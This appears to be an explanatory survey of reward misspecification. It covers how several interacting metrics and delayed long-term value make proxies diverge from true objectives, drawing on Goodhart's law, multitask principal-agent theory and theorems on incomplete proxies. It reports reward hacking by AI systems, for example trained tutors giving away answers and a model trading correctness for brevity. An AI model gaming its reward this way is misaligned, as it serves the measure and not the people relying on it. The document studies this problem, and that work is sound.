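# Reward misspecification with several interacting metrics and unobserved long-term value

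## Rewards, proxies and the objectives they stand for

Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward an AI system learns from and the true objective, which is whatever the people responsible for the system want from it, whether or not they can measure it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher rewards. Developers use these methods to train robots, traffic controllers and, late in training, large language models. The reward has to come from something measurable, and a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the true objective is called a proxy. Training on a proxy works well until the system finds behaviour that scores high without serving the true objective.

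Specifying a reward is hard for two reasons. First, most systems are evaluated on several metrics at once, and raising one can lower another, including some that nobody records. Second, the outcome that matters most to people often appears months or years after the system acts, too late to use as a reward in training.

### How a policy learns from a reward

A policy is the rule that picks the system's next action from what has happened so far. For a language model it amounts to the probabilities of each possible continuation of a conversation. The return of one run through a task is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

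$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The return excludes any benefit that appears after the run ends. The value of a policy, written $J(\pi)$, is its average return, and training searches for a policy with a higher $J$.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters as a maths tutor. For each problem, the tutor held eight complete conversations with a simulated pupil, which was another language model. Each conversation received a single score at its end. The algorithm compared the eight scores and made the tutor's words in the higher-scoring conversations more probable and its words in the lower-scoring ones less probable, without identifying which sentence helped the pupil.

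*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys several sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. A variant uses an AI judge instead of people. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer or run tests on the code. All of these methods lose information. Human raters favor an authoritative tone, an AI judge's biases carry over into the reward, and a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation. Wang and colleagues count a reward as misspecified whenever it does not rank the possible outputs in the same order as the true objective. Doubling every reward preserves this order and does not change the best policy.

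### Hackable pairs

To optimise a proxy is to run this search with the proxy's $J$ in place of the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that can go wrong. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

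Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, and a change of behaviour with that effect is reward hacking.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot can't partly clean a room. This is because cleaning the kitchen can make up for leaving one counted room dirty but can't outweigh it.

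That safety can disappear if the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, nine times in ten, and another always cleans only the kitchen. Their proxy values are 0.9 and 0, but their true values are 0.9 and 1, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one is constant. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so the value under each non-constant reward increases in a fixed direction across the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in the frequencies raises one value and lowers the other. Some useful unhackable pairs do exist for finite sets of policies, but that offers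 little reassurance about neural networks, which change by small continuous amounts.

The theorem is too strong to serve as a practical warning, as the paper acknowledges. Its definition counts disagreement between the proxy and the true reward in either direction, so a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable merely because some conceivable policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change. Training is unlikely to find that policy. Hacking also may not occur even when a pair of rewards is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over that policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, high average speed goes with short commutes as long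 as cars drive the way people usually do. Training on speed alone breaks the correlation, and commutes get worse. This definition seems better for judging a finished system, since it compares the result with a policy the owners could have kept. The strict definition is more useful before training, for finding ways a reward could be hacked.

### Several metrics and one score

Consider a hypothetical tutoring assistant. Its owners score each session on the number of exercises the pupil solves, the pupil's rating of the session, and the brevity of the tutor's replies. What they care about is what the pupil can do unaided a year later. Each of the three scores is a reward channel. Training needs a single number, so the owners also need an aggregation rule, the function that turns the channels into one, and the usual choice is a weighted sum:

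$$R = w_1 R_{\text{exercises}} + w_2 R_{\text{rating}} + w_3 R_{\text{brevity}}$$

Some sensible compromises cannot be reached by adjusting the weights. Suppose three candidate tutors are equally brief and score as follows on scales from 0 to 10.

| Tutor | Exercises solved | Pupil rating |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 10 | 2 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 |
| Chatty | 2 | 10 |

An option is on the Pareto front if no alternative does at least as well on every metric and better on one. All three tutors are on it. Owners who have watched pupils abandon the drilling tutor and learn little from the chatty one may well want the mixed tutor, but no weighted sum of the two metrics will select it. With weight $w$ on exercises and $1-w$ on ratings, the mixed tutor always scores 5, the drilling tutor scores $2 + 8w$ and the chatty one scores $10 - 8w$. The last two scores average 6 for every $w$, so at least one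 of them is always 6 or more. On a graph of the two metrics, the straight line from the drilling tutor to the chatty one passes through (6, 6), and the mixed tutor lies below it. Maximising a weighted sum never selects an option that lies below a line joining two others in this way.

A nonlinear rule can select the mixed tutor. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the mixed tutor gets 5 and the others get 2. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes a common nonlinear rule, Chebyshev scalarisation, which sets an ideal score for each metric and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. With ideal scores of (10, 10) and equal weights, the mixed tutor's largest shortfall is 5 and the others' is 8. In the experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), weighted sums struggled to find solutions in the non-convex parts of the Pareto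 front. Chebyshev scalarisation did much better there, though it also missed some solutions.

This argument has the same weakness as the cleaning robot example. If the owners can alternate at random between the drilling tutor and the chatty tutor, the averages are 6 and 6, which beats the mixed tutor on both metrics and removes the dent. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) uses this to defend weighted sums, since the range of achievable values has no dents once all stationary policies (those whose choice depends only on the current situation) are available. The paper also points out that bent (nonlinear) rules are awkward to train on, because standard algorithms rely on the return being a plain sum over steps. Alternating may not satisfy the tutor's owners, however, because a pupil who gets a joyless drill one day and a pleasant chat the next has good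 averages but never gets a balanced lesson.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained an AI tutor whose reward was a simulated pupil's success rate after the conversation, minus a penalty $\lambda$ whenever AI judges rejected the teaching. With $\lambda = 0$, the pupil's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, and the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the trade-off was much better: the pupil still gained 30.9 points, and the tutor gave away the solution in only 25.1% of conversations. With $\lambda = 1.5$, these figures fell to 21.2 points and 5.4%. But the run at $\lambda = 1.0$ did worse on both measures than the run at 1.25, so choosing a weight does not reliably select a particular point on the Pareto front.

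### Three faults in one tutor

The hypothetical tutor can fail its owners through three different faults, and a repair for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The reward may omit an attribute, meaning a single quality of an outcome that people care about, such as accuracy or lasting benefit. The tutor's reward depends on whether the exercise gets done, the pupil is pleased and the reply is short, but not on whether the pupil did the thinking. A tutor that hands over answers therefore scores well on all three measures. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a similar problem in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Access to a plain GPT-4 chat raised grades on practice problems by 48%, but once access ended, those students scored 17% below students who had never had it. A version with prompts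 designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127% and largely removed the harm. The missing attribute could be measured by a test without the tool, but it wasn't part of the practice grade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, omitting any attribute eventually leads to very bad outcomes.

Adding a better test to a reward does not automatically align it with the objective. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested a simulated pupil on a new variant of each problem, with the tutor's own words hidden, so that giving away the answer earned no extra reward. The tutor still gave it away in 61% of conversations, because the reward did not penalise doing so. When the reward also required the tutor to make correct statements and not give away the answer, the share fell to 31%, while the pupil's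 measured gain hardly changed. Each condition had only one training run, so the percentages are approximate, but it is fairly clear that training does not discourage a behaviour that leaves the reward unchanged.

The owners may also measure the right things but combine them badly. Suppose they add a test of unaided work and sum its score with brevity. Any tutor can be brief every time, but success on the test is harder to achieve. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model equally for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Asked for the remainder in a division problem, the model gave a wrong answer eight tokens long, whereas training on correctness alone had produced a right answer in 205. Differences in scale can cause a similar problem. According to *PEARL* (2026), a paper on training Socratic tutors,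 the metrics that vary most can dominate the updates when metrics are simply averaged. Pupil ratings that jump between 1 and 10 would outweigh a test score that moves between 4 and 6.

Some value appears too late to be used in training. Even if the owners had a complete list of attributes and a flawless aggregation rule, they would have to train the tutor before the year was over, and early results can mislead about late ones. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the random assignment of students to professors, which rules out the explanation that some professors got better students. Students whose professors got good results in the introductory mathematics course did significantly worse in the follow-on courses. Student ratings predicted achievement in the current course but predicted later achievement poorly. The study covered human professors, but two of the hypothetical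 tutor's three metrics look uncomfortably similar to these measures.

Evidence on AI tutors over such spans is thin. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Requiring mastery before moving on led more students to reach three correct answers in a row, but did not by itself improve learning as measured one week later. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of language-model tutors. Ten measured human learning directly, and one of those tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. The delay also affects what a tutor learns to do. After the training by Macina and colleagues, the share of the tutor's moves that assigned independent work fell to zero. The benefits of such work appear over several problems, and each training conversation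 covered only one. Owners can use an early signal in place of the late result, but that signal is another proxy.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which roughly match the tutor's faults. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the top scorer also selects for noise. This corresponds to missing attributes, since the best-rated of a hundred tutors owes its rating partly to charm. The extremal variant arises when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Cutting replies from 400 words to 100 may help, but cutting them to 8 leaves no room for teaching. Weights chosen on ordinary sessions become a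 bad combination in the same way. The causal variant occurs when an intervention on the proxy bypasses whatever linked it to the goal. Solved exercises predict later skill because solving them takes practice, so a tutor that supplies the answers raises the count without the practice. This is the main danger when an early signal stands in for late value. The adversarial variant requires other people with their own goals, such as pupils who give top ratings to any tutor that does their homework, and it can aggravate all three faults. The match is weakest for bad combination, because Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single metric and remark only that several metrics behave similarly.

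The harm from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. For example, a tutor's rating that is usually slightly wrong is a much safer target than one that is nearly always accurate but wildly wrong for a few kinds of reply.

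## Why rewarding some qualities costs the others

Rewarding some qualities damages the unrewarded ones only if the two are linked, usually through a shared resource such as a teacher's working day, the length of a reply or a user's attention. Without such a link, a tutor that nobody scores on politeness may stay polite. Economists worked out the consequences of this link for employees, and AI researchers later adapted the argument to reward functions.

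### The multitask model

The standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Its main example is a proposal to pay schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

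In the model, a teacher puts effort $e_1$ into basic skills and $e_2$ into higher-order thinking. The school values the result at $B(e_1, e_2)$, and the teacher bears a personal cost $c(e_1, e_2)$. Tests pick up only the basic skills, and with some error: the score is $x = e_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Pay is linear in the score,

$$w = \alpha x + \beta,$$

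so $\alpha$ is the strength of the incentive and $\beta$ is the fixed part of the salary. Linear pay is more than a mathematical convenience. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the example of a salesperson with a bonus for passing a monthly target. Once she has passed it, or has no hope of doing so, she does better by moving sales into the next month. Under linear pay one more sale is always worth the same to her.

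The teacher dislikes risk, so noisy pay is worth less than a steady salary with the same average. The difference in the model is $\tfrac12 r\sigma^2\alpha^2$, where $r$ measures risk aversion. The school has to make up for it, while $\beta$ only moves money from one party to the other. The best $\alpha$ therefore maximises their joint surplus,

$$B(e_1,e_2) - c(e_1,e_2) - \tfrac12 r\sigma^2\alpha^2,$$

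given that the teacher will choose whatever efforts suit the teacher.

Subscripts denote partial derivatives, so $c_1$ is the marginal cost of effort on basic skills. The teacher raises $e_1$ until $c_1 = \alpha$, and raises $e_2$ until $c_2 = 0$. Under the second condition, the teacher still puts some effort into thinking skills, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers enjoy some of this work and will do it unpaid until more of it becomes a burden.

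The cross term $c_{12}$ is how much extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. If it is positive the tasks are substitutes, and if it is negative they are complements. When the school raises $\alpha$ slightly, the teacher's two conditions change as follows:

$$c_{11}\,de_1 + c_{12}\,de_2 = d\alpha, \qquad c_{12}\,de_1 + c_{22}\,de_2 = 0.$$

The right-hand equation gives $de_2 = -(c_{12}/c_{22})\,de_1$, which is the effort that moves out of thinking skills for each unit that moves into basic skills. Putting this into the left-hand equation gives $de_1 = d\alpha / (c_{11} - c_{12}^2/c_{22})$. The joint surplus changes by

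$$(B_1 - \alpha)\,de_1 + B_2\,de_2 - r\sigma^2\alpha\,d\alpha,$$

and setting this to zero yields

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,c_{12}/c_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(c_{11} - c_{12}^2/c_{22}\right)}.$$

This agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the teacher. The numerator is the value of a unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces, and the denominator accounts for risk. The result depends on whether the tasks compete for the teacher's time. The school's preference for having both skills together (the cross term of $B$) does not appear in the formula.

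Suppose both kinds of effort are worth 1 at the margin, and $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$ are 1. The middle column below gives the best incentive for several values of the cross term when $r\sigma^2$ is 1. The right-hand column gives it when $r\sigma^2$ is 0, because the test is perfectly accurate or the teacher doesn't mind risk.

| Cross term $c_{12}$ | Best $\alpha$, with $r\sigma^2 = 1$ | Best $\alpha$, with $r\sigma^2 = 0$ |
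|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (complements) | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 0 | 0 |

Moderate competition between the tasks cuts the incentive from 0.50 to about 0.29. If the tasks help each other, the school should pay more for test scores than it would if thinking skills did not exist.

Suppose the teacher's cost is $c = \tfrac12 e_1^2 + \tfrac12 e_2^2 + \tfrac12 e_1e_2 - \tfrac32(e_1+e_2)$, where the last term is the teacher's enjoyment of the work, and the test measures basic skills without error. With no incentive, the teacher puts 1 unit of effort into each task and the joint surplus is 3.50. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the efforts are 1.67 on basic skills and 0.67 on the other task, and the surplus rises to 3.67. With $\alpha = 1$, which pays the teacher exactly what basic skills are worth, the efforts are 2.33 and 0.33,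 and the surplus falls back to 3.50, the same as with no incentive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more extreme case. A homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time, which anyone can check, and to work with care, which the contract can't specify. The contractor must divide their attention between the two, and without any care the job is worthless. The best contract then has no incentive for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. With a flat fee, the contractor is willing to work up to some number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible split. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their attention into finishing on time, and a penalty for punctuality would lead them to put it all into care.

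The evidence that firms behave like this is decent but indirect. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronic components industry, where the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force instead of using independent agents. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of extra sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. Holmström's lecture adds examples of incentives failing. Managers at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet daily sales targets, opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools. Scandals are a biased sample, since bonus schemes that work are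 rarely investigated, but they do show how people respond when the pressure is high enough.

### What carries over to an AI system

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, treats a reward function as a contract that cannot cover every situation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to reward hacking, and argues that the model suits AI unusually well because the structure of the performance metric is so transparent. Developers can read a hand-written reward and see what it omits, but this is much harder with a reward model learned from human ratings.

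An AI system has no risk aversion, so the denominator of the formula drops out and the right-hand column of the table applies. The effect of competition between tasks remains. Risk also matters less in the economics than the derivation suggests, and Holmstrom and Milgrom call it "not essential" to their analysis.

An AI system is constrained by limited resources rather than fatigue. A language model's reply has limited tokens, an agent has limited time and tool calls, and a recommender has limited screen space and user attention. Suppose a reply has room for 400 tokens and the reward counts only whether the solution is correct. Explanation then earns no reward and uses tokens that could have gone into checking the solution, much like the contractor's hours. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) makes a related comparison between tasks that compete in a worker's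 cost function and limits on which combinations of output qualities a model can produce.

Two parts of the analogy should not be taken too literally: the contractor does unpaid work willingly, and will follow a request about how to divide it. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the behaviour it already has before reward training, such as a habit of explaining its steps. That behaviour persists only to the extent that the training doesn't change it.

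The other difficulty is that shrinking a reward doesn't always weaken the incentive. Halving a teacher's bonus changes what the teacher does, because the teacher weighs the bonus against the effort of earning it. But when a training run has only one reward, the best policy stays the same if that reward is halved. Weakening an AI system's incentive instead means giving the reward less weight relative to other rewards, penalizing the system for moving away from the starting model, or training it less.

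Rewarding a measure can also cause waste when activities do not compete for a budget. Holmström describes a case with no noise or risk in which the measure combines real work and manipulation, $x = e_1 + e_2$, but only $e_1$ has value. For example, a reward model might give equal credit for accuracy ($e_1$) and confident polish ($e_2$). If each costs half its square, an agent with incentive $\alpha$ supplies $\alpha$ of both, and the net value is $\alpha - \alpha^2$. This peaks at 0.25 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and falls to zero at $\alpha = 1$. The loss comes from the effort spent on polish, which is rewarded but has no value.

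Holmstrom and Milgrom model long-run value as an asset, such as a machine or a firm's goodwill, whose change in value nobody can measure at the time. If the firm owns the asset, any positive reward for current output draws the worker's attention away from looking after it, so a fixed wage is best. If the worker owns the asset, strong rewards for output become safe, because the worker also bears any later loss in its value. Strong rewards may even be necessary, since an owner may otherwise be too cautious. This is how they explain the difference between franchisees and employed managers. An AI system could be in the franchisee's position only if its reward included the later value, which someone would have to observe or predict before training ended.

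### A reward that covers only some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell removed wages and effort from the problem and kept the competition for resources. In their model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. True utility $U(s)$ measures how well the state serves people's true objective. It is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lower bound $b_i$. The designers give the system a proxy that rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the system moves through feasible states towards the highest proxy score.

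Their Theorem 1 shows that if the system settles at some state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its bound. The system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. This would raise the proxy score, so the system could not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some difficulty, so they reward the sum of those two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a starting point with high diversity and well-being but give no numbers. We can use $(1, 1, 7,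 7)$, with zero as the lower bound, and assume the system shifts resources evenly.

| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For most of the proxy's increase, true utility rises too, going from 16 to 20 as the proxy goes from 2 to 10. After that, the proxy keeps rising but true utility falls. The tradeoff is worst at the end, where true utility drops by about 1.9 points while the proxy gains its last 0.14 points.

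The turning point depends on a ratio that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity: how much true utility an attribute adds for each unit of resource it takes,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

In the recommender this is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so moving resources from well-being to revenue gains more than it loses. At $(5,5,5,5)$ all four values are equal, and from then on every transfer to a rewarded attribute loses more than it gains. The same proxy is therefore an excellent guide at the start and a bad one after this point.

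The result also depends on how many attributes the designers omit. From this starting point, where true utility is 16, rewarding any two attributes lowers it to 14.1. Rewarding three equally leaves the system with 5.8 of each and, as Theorem 1 requires, none of the fourth. The owners are still better off, because true utility rises to 17.3, though the best possible value is 20.

### Lower bounds and the size of the loss

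Theorem 1 therefore shows that the omitted attributes suffer, but not that people are worse off overall. Theorem 2 is stronger. It assumes that for every $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have true utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction violates the resource constraint or brings true utility below $u$. Under this condition, for any $u$, however low, any such incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower if the attribute's lower bound is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails if the sets are not compact.

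The argument resembles the one for Theorem 1. Some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least $u$. From that state, the system can lower an omitted attribute slightly, if the bound permits, and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score further. So the states with the highest proxy scores are worth less than $u$, and a system that keeps increasing its proxy score will end up in one of them.

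The harm from optimising a proxy depends heavily on how low the attributes it omits can fall. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a simple example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, the resource constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither attribute can go below zero. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at about $(4.25, 0)$, worth 4.25, which is a loss if it started from $(3, 3)$, worth 6, but a small gain if it started from $(2, 2)$, worth 4. If beauty can instead fall to −100, the system ends with happiness of 4.32 and true utility of −95.7. Because the proxy omits beauty, the system gives up 100 more units of it to gain 0.07 of happiness.

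Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is a conditional result about worlds of the second kind. Neth objects that it is too weak, because nothing guarantees that the lower bounds in a real problem are low enough, as the start from $(2, 2)$ illustrates. He also objects that it is too strong, because the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. For example, compressing $x + y$ into the range between 0 and 1 violates the condition but leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the system still finishes in the corner with no beauty.

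Neth proposes conditions that fit the phenomenon better. One of them, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The condition only requires a ranking of states, so utility doesn't need to be unbounded or have any particular scale.

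Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. The recommender starting at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ does not meet this condition, since a state with no well-being and 5.8 of everything else is worth 17.3, more than the initial 16. The recommender still makes people worse off, because it removes diversity as well. A weaker condition would cover this case by requiring only that the start be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their minimum. The best such state here is worth 14.1, less than the initial 16.

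The most important assumption may be the least conspicuous one, that everything rises strictly with each attribute. In the reviews that NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, published with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, one reviewer complained that these requirements are "doing a lot of work". For the resource constraint, this means that giving up some of any attribute always frees resources for the others. That is an empirical claim, and it can be false. If unhappy users leave a platform, lowering their well-being eventually lowers advertising revenue too, so a system that maximises revenue would have a reason to keep them reasonably happy (the complements row of the earlier table). The worry is that this complementarity may hold only over part of the range. A platform can need users content enough to stay and still profit from making them less content than they would like to be.

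Competition between attributes does not always cause a loss, either. Leaving an attribute out of the proxy is harmless if the resources it would use always do more good elsewhere. In another of Neth's examples, the two attributes satisfy $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$ alone. The system drives $x$ to its lower bound, which also maximizes true utility, because a unit of resource always adds twice as much utility in $y$ as in $x$.

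### Proxies that mention every attribute

The theorems apply to proxies that ignore some attributes completely. Designers who know this could try to list everything that matters and accept a crude formula. It is an open question in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model whether this would be enough, and later writers have credited Neth with raising that question as an objection.

Neth calls a proxy that covers only some of the attributes people value a subset proxy. He notes that a proxy could instead depend on everything that matters but have a simpler form. For example, someone whose true utility is a weighted sum of two attributes, but who has no idea of the weights, might just add the attributes up. A proxy might also depend on something people don't value in itself but believe is correlated with what they do value. Neth lists these possibilities as limitations of the model, but still thinks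 subset proxies are worth studying because some things are so hard to measure. He does not suggest that complete but crude proxies are safe, and the paper argues that maximising a fixed proxy tends to go wrong in the long run.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define a tradeoff proxy as one that rises strictly with every attribute people care about, as true utility does, but may exchange one attribute for another at different rates than true utility does. They then ask what happens as optimisation pressure grows without limit. Optimisation pressure is how far training or search moves behaviour towards the highest proxy score.

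How far optimizing a proxy that covers every attribute can reduce true utility depends on which feasible states are on the Pareto front. If the feasible set is bounded, every state on the front is the unique maximum of some tradeoff proxy. The proxy is built around a surface that touches the feasible set only at the chosen state and is sloped so that the proxy increases in every attribute. Optimizing a proxy that covers every attribute can therefore reduce true utility to its value at the worst state on the front, but no lower.

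Their example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant kitchen. It is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Because it has a budget for ingredients, buying better ones makes customers happier but reduces the number of meals. At one end of the Pareto front, the set of best possible tradeoffs, the agent serves the most meals and satisfaction is zero. At least one proxy that increases with both attributes has its maximum there, so an agent can be rewarded for satisfaction, measure it perfectly, and still sacrifice all of it.

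For example, let $m$ be meals and $q$ be satisfaction, let the feasible mixes satisfy $m^2 + q^2 \le 100$, and suppose the owners value $m + q$. They would choose about 7.1 of each, worth 14.1. An agent that maximises $m + 0.01q$ picks about 10.0 meals and 0.1 satisfaction, worth 10.1 to the owners. The agent still prefers more satisfaction when that doesn't reduce meals, but it will hardly ever give up a meal for it.

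Mentioning every attribute still guarantees that the agent will never choose a state if another feasible state is better in every respect. The restaurant agent, for example, will not waste ingredients. A subset proxy lacks this guarantee, so an omitted attribute can fall to its lowest level for a negligible gain elsewhere, as beauty did in Neth's example. A tradeoff proxy can reach the worst feasible state only if that state is also on the Pareto front. Cross and colleagues give a tilted, diamond-shaped feasible set where this happens, but concede that such a shape is "not terribly natural".

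### From possible losses to likely ones

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, and their other results are also existence proofs. In one, an agent controls two railway switches, which together give four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A proxy can match people's values for the first three and still assign the crash a value of 1. In another, the set of possible states is continuous, and training guarantees that the proxy differs noticeably from true utility only over some tiny fraction of the states. However tiny that fraction is, adding a very narrow spike to the true utility function at the worst state produces a catastrophic proxy that meets the guarantee.

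Such results show that a test of average agreement cannot rule out disaster, but they don't establish how often training would produce a proxy like this. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call the spiked proxy unnatural and point out that calculating its probability would require a distribution over the proxies that training produces. A distribution that favors simple functions is a natural candidate, but its probabilities depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

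A crude distribution illustrates the gap in the railway example. Suppose training replaces one of the four values, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the crash only if the crash's value is the one replaced and the new value exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 1 in 40.

The more options there are, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one has been scored wrongly. Suppose there are 1,000 states. Ten have random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of the correctly scored states gets 0.9. The chance that at least one of the ten beats 0.9 is about 65%. If that happens, the top-scoring state is an arbitrary one of the ten, probably mediocre and probably not the worst available. The result is worse if errors cluster on bad states, and there is some reason to expect this when a system earns reward by convincing people that bad work is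 good.

The shape of the feasible set can matter more than the errors. In the restaurant example with the curved limit $m^2 + q^2 \le 100$, owners value $m + q$, but the agent maximises a weighted sum with the wrong weights. The agent loses at most 29% of the best possible value, which happens when all the weight is on one attribute. If the weights are equally likely to point in any direction between the two axes, the agent loses more than a quarter of the value in only about 8% of cases.

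If the limit is instead a straight line, $m + q \le 10$, and owners value $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{q}$, they would choose 5 of each. The worst loss is again 29%, but even slightly unequal weights send the agent to one end of the line, so the worst loss occurs practically every time. An owner would therefore much prefer the restaurant with the curved limit, although an existence theorem does not distinguish between the two.

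Research on Goodhart's law uses a different kind of distribution, one over the options a system might choose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who began this line of work with a result on the tails of a proxy's errors, suggest as an example the neural networks produced by 100,000 steps of training from random starting values. With such a distribution, one can ask how the average true score of the options above a proxy-score threshold changes as the threshold rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a gradual shift from the weak form of the law to the strong form as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which the proxy stays informative throughout and the goal approaches its maximum.

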